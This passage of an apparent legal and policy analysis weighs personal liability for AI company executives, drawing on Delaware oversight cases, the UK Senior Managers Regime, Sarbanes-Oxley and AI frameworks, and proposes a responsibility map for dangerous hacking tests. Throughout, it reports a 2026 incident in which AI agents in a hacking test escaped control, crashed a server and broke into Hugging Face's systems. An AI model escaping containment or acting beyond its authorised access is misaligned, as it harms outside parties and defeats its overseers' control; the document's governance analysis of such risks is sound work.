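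In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed going further with the Corporate Executive Accountability Act, which Congress never passed. It would have allowed prison sentences for executives who negligently permitted certain violations at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. These included violations affecting the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or of a state. An attack on one company's servers would rarely affect that many people, but a failure in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might.

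Under Britain's Bribery Act, a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A legislature could similarly make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent an AI agent from breaking into someone else's systems. Prosecutors would not have to identify a person who chose the target, and a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed a sound safety framework. Such a law would fit the July attack better than existing computer-crime law does. However, prosecutors could charge an executive only if the legislature added a separate offence for individuals.

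Personal criminal liability can also make an escape harder to investigate. Americans can refuse to give evidence that might incriminate them, but companies cannot. An engineer who might go to prison for an escape has good reason not to say how it happened, just when other developers need to know. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting people who report an escape promptly, or by limiting the offence to reckless conduct.

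### The duty to oversee the company

Directors also owe duties to the company itself. If they ignore a serious danger and it costs the company money, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so a victim like Hugging Face would get nothing from such a claim.

The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. The Delaware court's decision matters to AI companies because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in that state. Under *Caremark* and later rulings, directors are liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting important risks, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and the judge in *Caremark* called this kind of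 claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to start some claims against directors for failing to oversee their company. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim continue because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and the case later settled for $60 million. Controlling dangerous models is arguably as central to an AI developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

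In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, normally limited to their own area of responsibility. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The case ended without a finding against him. The ruling could still matter to AI companies because a head of safety or security usually sees warnings long before the board does.

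#### How this applies to a broken safety commitment

OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, so shareholders would struggle to claim that the board made no effort. They would have a better chance of showing that someone ignored warnings. The *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings would be a starting point for a claim against officers, although dismissing a warning after an honest but poor assessment is not bad faith.

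Directors' own statements could also affect their liability. Tom's Hardware reports that Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, said in September that there was "a meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI, and that the company was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The statement helps protect Christiano because it shows that he did not ignore the danger. Any colleagues who heard it and did nothing could no longer say that they were unaware of the problem.

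The closest precedent favours directors. After the SolarWinds hack, the company's shareholders complained that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed their claim in 2022. He doubted that poor oversight of a business risk could make directors liable when the company had not broken the law, and he found no sign of bad faith.

For an AI company, the result may therefore depend on whether a statute requires it to keep its promise. Directors who ignore a breach of a voluntary pledge can say that they took a business risk. They could not use that defense if they knowingly let the company break a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, because they would have let it break the law. In the earlier example, skipping eight weeks of promised testing saved $50 million, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A board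 that chose to skip the tests and pay the penalty would probably be acting in bad faith, because Delaware law does not let directors break the law for profit. Shareholders would still have to show that the decision cost the company more than it gained, for example because customers left after the breach became public.

#### Kupor's claim about the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 requires each signatory to have an outside auditor who reports to a committee of its board. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom President Trump chose to run the federal personnel office, claimed in October that these auditors expose directors to personal liability. The companies promised nothing that a court can enforce directly, so if Kupor is right, the Accord is stronger than it looks.

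Kupor has a point that an audit can create evidence against directors. Suppose an auditor tells the committee in March that agents can escape from the company's test machines. The directors do nothing, and in June an agent escapes and costs the company $200 million. The audit gives shareholders a dated document showing what the directors knew, when the directors could otherwise have said that nobody had told them. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a proper reason inspect material that the board or its committees received, so they may be able to get the report before they sue.

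But the directors' liability would come from their duty of oversight, which existed before the Accord. Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors ignored the auditor's report in bad faith. If the directors discussed the report and paid for a partial fix that failed, the directors would probably win. Because the Accord is not a law, an auditor's finding that a company had broken it would be less dangerous for directors than a finding that the company had broken SB 53.

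For a conscientious board, an audit mainly reduces the risk of liability, because it shows that the directors set up a way to learn about problems. A board that feared the results might choose a lenient auditor or define the audit narrowly. The Accord makes this possible because the company selects its own auditor. Kupor's claim was still untested in early December, before the deadline for hiring an auditor.

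### Who finally pays

An executive may not have to pay a judgment against her out of her own pocket. Three kinds of protection can shift the cost to others, but Delaware law limits each.

*Indemnification* is a company's payment of its managers' legal costs and, where the law allows, of what a court orders them to pay. The manager must have acted in good faith and in what she reasonably believed to be the company's interests. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can cover her legal costs but not the damages, because it would be paying them to itself.

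*Directors' and officers' insurance* can cover damages that the company is unable or not allowed to pay. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion often applies only after a court's final decision. Defendants who settle before then normally keep their cover, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Boeing's directors settled in 2021, after shareholders sued over two crashes that had killed 346 people, and their insurers paid the whole $237.5 million.

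In Delaware, a clause in a company's charter (its founding document) can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Since 2022, the state has allowed similar clauses for senior officers, but these do not apply when shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

The table shows who would bear a $5 million loss in different cases, assuming the company has a charter clause and enough insurance.

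| What the claimant proves | Who bears the $5 million |
|---|---|
| An executive acting in good faith carelessly harmed another business | The company, which may recover some of it from its insurer |
| The same, but the company is bankrupt | The insurer |
| A director carelessly cost the company money | The company, because the charter clause blocks the claim |
| An officer carelessly cost the company money, and shareholders sue on its behalf | The insurer, because the charter clause does not apply and the company cannot pay |
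| A director ignored warnings in bad faith | The insurer if the policy covers it, and otherwise the director |
| An executive owes civil penalties to California for unfair competition | The company if she acted in good faith, and otherwise the executive |
| An executive committed deliberate fraud | The executive |

California bars insurers from paying civil penalties when the attorney general wins an unfair competition case. The company might still be able to pay an executive's penalty, so a state that wants her to pay it herself should require her in any settlement to refuse reimbursement. The Securities and Exchange Commission often does this.

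Directors very rarely pay with their own money. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors (those who are not also managers) of American public companies had done so, and found 13. One involved WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Its former outside directors paid about $25 million of their own money, largely because the pension fund leading the lawsuit refused to settle for insurance money alone. A state that sues an AI executive could also refuse to settle unless the executive pays personally.

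## Naming a responsible officer in advance

Claims against executives usually begin after something has gone wrong, when investigators have to work out who made a decision and what that person knew. A rule can settle much of this beforehand by requiring a company to name a responsible officer for each important duty, a senior person who must ensure that the company meets the duty and is personally accountable if it does not.

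Before a school trip, a head teacher might write down that Ms Grant will carry the children's allergy medicine. If the medicine is left behind, no teacher can say they thought somebody else had packed it. But Ms Grant also needs the means to carry out this duty, and she could fairly complain if nobody had given her the key to the medicine cupboard.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), quotes the commission's conclusion that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA),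 which regulates how financial firms behave.

Since March 2016, a bank has needed a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to its most senior posts. Each of these senior managers has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties that person answers for. The bank must assign certain duties, such as responsibility for its approach to outsourcing, and draw up a map of how it divides responsibility among its managers. A regulator can therefore spot an unassigned duty before it causes trouble.

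#### Reasonable steps and the burden of proof

A senior manager is not liable for everything that goes wrong in her area. The test is in *Misconduct* (2020), a section of the Financial Services and Markets Act, and it has four parts:

- she was a senior manager at the time
- her firm broke a regulatory requirement
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened
- she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in her position to prevent or stop it

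Parliament first put the burden of proof on the manager. The March 2016 version of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* treated her as guilty of misconduct once the regulator had established the first three parts, unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Many people protested that this was unfair, according to Mondaq's *UK Senior Managers Regime reasonable steps more of the same*. Since 10 May 2016, when the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* changed the wording, the regulator has had to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

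Who has the burden of proof matters most when records are missing. Suppose an AI company's head of security says she told her team to check a test environment, but nobody recorded it. She would probably lose if she had the burden of proof, but if the regulator had it, she might win because she kept poor records. A legislature could avoid both results by leaving the burden on the regulator, requiring the officer to record what she checked, and letting a court hold a missing record against her.

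#### The Abarca and Staley fines

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer platform in April 2018. Its online, telephone and branch services failed almost immediately. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) relies heavily on Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with its main supplier, SABIS, a company in the same banking group.

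About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying partly on qualified assurances from its own suppliers. Abarca vouched for SABIS's readiness without checking whether it had examined those assurances critically. The board's papers did not include the letter. The PRA fined him £81,620 under its own conduct rule, which also requires reasonable steps. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled.

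This is a useful precedent for AI testing because developers also rely on suppliers' assurances. If a testing firm wrote that it expected its machines to be offline by Monday, and the developer's head of security told the board that they were offline, she would be making much the same mistake as Abarca.

The fines against Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, are larger but less relevant, because they concerned his own behaviour and regulators did not need a responsibilities map to identify him. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. He later approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in finance and set a second fine of £1.1 million, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

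A fine like Abarca's would barely affect a highly paid AI executive. Suppose she will earn a $500,000 bonus for launching a model on time, and there is a 20% chance that a regulator will punish her for skipping a promised test. The fine would have to reach $2.5 million to cancel out the bonus. Abarca's fine was worth roughly $100,000, so its expected cost at those odds would be $20,000. A ban from the industry could cost her far more.

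### Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. Each of them certifies, among other things, that:

- they have read the report and, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission
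- the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated whether its disclosure controls work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and certain kinds of fraud

Section 906 requires a second certificate. An officer who signs it carelessly commits no crime under the section, but one who signs knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer acts wilfully.

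It can be hard to prove what an officer knew. At HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits, former finance chief Weston Smith pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is stricter. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling its shares, in the year after it first published those accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that they must repay even if someone else committed the misconduct. An AI law could likewise require the officer who certified a test to return her bonus if the certificate was wrong, without sending her to prison for an honest mistake.

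If OpenAI listed its shares, Sam Altman would also have to certify its reports under Section 302. The certificate covers the whole report, not just the accounts, so he would be certifying any statement in it about how the company contains its models.

### Did either law change how people behave?

The evidence on the British regime is mostly what people in finance say about it. The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and around 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Of the senior managers who took part, 94% observed positive changes. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms the PRA supervised. The survey also had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime.

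UK Finance, the industry's trade body, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior industry insiders. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves.

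There is less objective evidence of the regime's effects. The PRA could not tell whether it had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after misconduct. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 reports of senior managers breaking its conduct rules, with about 7,850 senior posts approved, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. This rate of roughly one report per 490 posts could mean that managers behaved well or that firms rarely reported breaches.

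The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. In late 2024, Hickman and Brener still described formal enforcement as low. Their full paper, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the low level of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends. That may be true in banking, where supervisors talk to firms all year, but no public body yet supervises AI companies so closely.

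Researchers have better data on Sarbanes-Oxley because listed companies publish their accounts. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined accounts from 1987 to 2005 for signs that managers were making profits look better than they were. After the law passed, managers relied less on favourable accounting estimates. But they more often improved reported profits by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which auditors find harder to challenge. An AI officer who had to certify that tests took place might similarly keep the tests but make them easier.

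That study cannot isolate the effect of the certificates, because the same law tightened auditing and the scandals had caused widespread alarm. Two other studies looked at an order in the summer of 2002 that made the heads of 947 large companies swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found no unusual movement in share prices when companies certified their accounts. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies in the group and found that certification raised their share prices. Both studies measured what investors believed, so they cannot show whether executives became more honest.

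### Who AI rules and company frameworks name

The European Union's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on dividing responsibility for AI risks. Under Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, a company must specify who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the whole system is adequate. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

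A company can satisfy the commitment by assigning oversight to a board committee and risk management to the executives who run research and products. A different executive who does not run those businesses, such as a chief risk officer, must then do the monitoring. This separation is valuable because the person who wants the test results should not be the only one deciding whether the test is safe. But the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, not the executives the company names.

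The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff to ensure compliance. The Act's duties fell on large developers, as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, so it set no separate penalty for the designated staff. The later amendment brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its internal governance but doesn't require it to name anyone. SB 53 does require large developers to share anonymous internal safety reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

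California came closer to personal liability with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Early drafts required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly lied could have gone to prison. In August 2024 the bill's author removed that penalty after criticism from the industry. The final text still required the officer to sign an annual statement and describe how they had verified it, including what materials they had reviewed, which would have made it hard to sign without checking anything.

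Companies have also created such posts themselves. Anthropic's October 2024 policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions, handles reports of non-compliance and tells the board about serious ones. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist. In a draft framework from early 2025, xAI planned to have a "risk owner" for each major danger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions.

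| Rule or document | Does it require a named person or post? | Is that person liable under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for managing and monitoring risk | No |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Yes, senior staff responsible for compliance | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| SB 1047, early drafts | Yes, a senior officer who certifies compliance | Yes, for perjury |
| SB 1047, final version | Yes, a senior officer who signs the statement | No separate penalty |
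| Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | Yes, the Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, the chief executive or his designate | No |

Most frameworks don't describe an executive risk officer. Companies could improve more in governance than in any other area by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues put the best achievable governance score at 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

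A position within a company can also have some legal force. If a company promises in its SB 53 framework not to run any dangerous test without a certain officer's approval, it could owe a penalty for doing so.

### A responsibility map for a dangerous test

Suppose a company wants to measure how well an unreleased model can hack with its safeguards off. The company could use the one-page map below, naming a person and a deputy for each post.

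| Duty | Officer | What the officer must do | Power the officer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Head of research | Sign a document giving the purpose of the test, the number of runs and the end date | To start the test once the head of security has certified it |
| Certify | Head of security | Have a team try to break out of the test environment, then sign a list of what it checked | To block the test by refusing to sign |
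| Stop | Head of safety | Put a named person on watch at all times, and stop the test if an agent does something nobody can explain | To cut the connection without asking anyone, a power that the person on watch shares |
| Restart | Head of safety | Sign an explanation of what went wrong and how the company has fixed it | To keep the test closed for as long as necessary |
| Report | Head of incident response | Warn any affected organisation within 24 hours, and tell the attorney general and the board's safety committee within 72 hours | To see every log and send the report without the chief executive's approval |

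Three rules would go at the bottom of the page. The head of research may not hold any of the other posts. An officer may delegate the work but still answers for it. A chief executive who overrules an officer must sign the decision and answer for it.

The report should not come from the legal department, because the company might then try to keep the records confidential as legal advice. Putting the head of safety in charge of both stopping and restarting tests prevents a research team from restarting a test that the safety team has just stopped, but it puts a lot of pressure on one person.

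#### Applying the map to the Hugging Face attack

The public record of the attack shows several points at which one of these officers would have had to act.

| What happened in 2026 | Who would have had to act | What an investigator would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it | Head of safety | The reason for letting it continue |
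| 4 July: the agents crashed an internal server | Head of safety | The time at which somebody stopped the test |
| 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Head of safety and head of security | The signed explanation of the crash and a new certificate |
| The weekend of the attack: agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Head of safety | The name of the person on watch and the alerts that person saw |
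| The following days: according to California, OpenAI learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face | Head of incident response | The time of the first warning and the logs available by then |

The map would probably have made the most difference at the restart on 7 July. The head of safety could not have signed without an explanation of the crash, so the tests would not have resumed. A carefully reasoned but wrong explanation would still have allowed them to resume, and the attack might still have happened.

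Some officers would be more exposed than others under a British-style test of reasonable steps. A head of security whose team had seriously tried to break out would have a good defence, because the flaw that let the agents out was unknown, while a head of safety who had left nobody on watch over the weekend would have a much weaker one. An investigation might also clear people. For example, the chief executive's signature on the decision to restart the tests would protect a head of safety who had refused to restart them and been overruled.

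The map would be only an internal policy unless a law gave it force. A legislature could let the attorney general seek a penalty from an officer if the company failed to carry out a duty assigned to her and she had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The legislature would also have to decide whether the company could pay the penalty for her.

### Objections to naming officers

A company might use a named officer as a scapegoat. Abarca is the only person known to have paid a fine over TSB's failed IT migration, although the board had approved the plan. But the PRA also fined the bank £18.9 million after a discount for settling, more than 200 times what Abarca paid. A named officer should therefore be liable in addition to the company, never instead of it. The chief executive should also have a duty of his own, such as making sure each officer has enough staff, so that he cannot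 simply blame the person below him.

Rules like these can also create a lot of paperwork. British firms complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for small changes such as temporary cover. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government agreed to repeal the detailed statutory rules on these statements and let the regulators write their own. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* also warns that firms may treat compliance with the regime as proof of a sound culture. An AI law could limit the paperwork by requiring maps only for a few dangerous decisions, and by asking officers to describe what they checked instead of ticking a box.

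Good candidates may refuse a post that carries personal liability. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought that the British regime had little effect on recruitment, and did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". But several firms told the government's consultation that the regime put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Both sources could be biased, because the firms wanted lighter rules and most of the interviewees had stayed in the industry. The risk may be greater in AI, because few people can judge whether a test environment will contain an advanced model. A clear defence for officers who take reasonable steps would make the post easier to fill.

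The most serious objection is that an officer may take the blame for something she could not control. Sometimes this is the company's fault, for instance if it makes a junior manager responsible for safety but lets the head of research ignore her. The British test offers some protection, because the regulator has to show that she was responsible for managing the activity. An AI law could go further by making an appointment invalid unless the officer has the power to stop the work and direct access to the board.

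The technology may also leave her with little control. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review, a July 2026 report on AI in British retail finance, warns that people may nominally monitor an AI system without having meaningful control over it, which makes it hard for a manager to show that she took reasonable steps. The same could happen to an officer who is supposed to watch hundreds of agents that act faster than anyone can read their logs. She can still decide how many agents to run at once, whether to give them internet access, and when to refuse a test her team cannot follow. It is fairer to judge her on those decisions than on whether she predicted what a particular agent would do.
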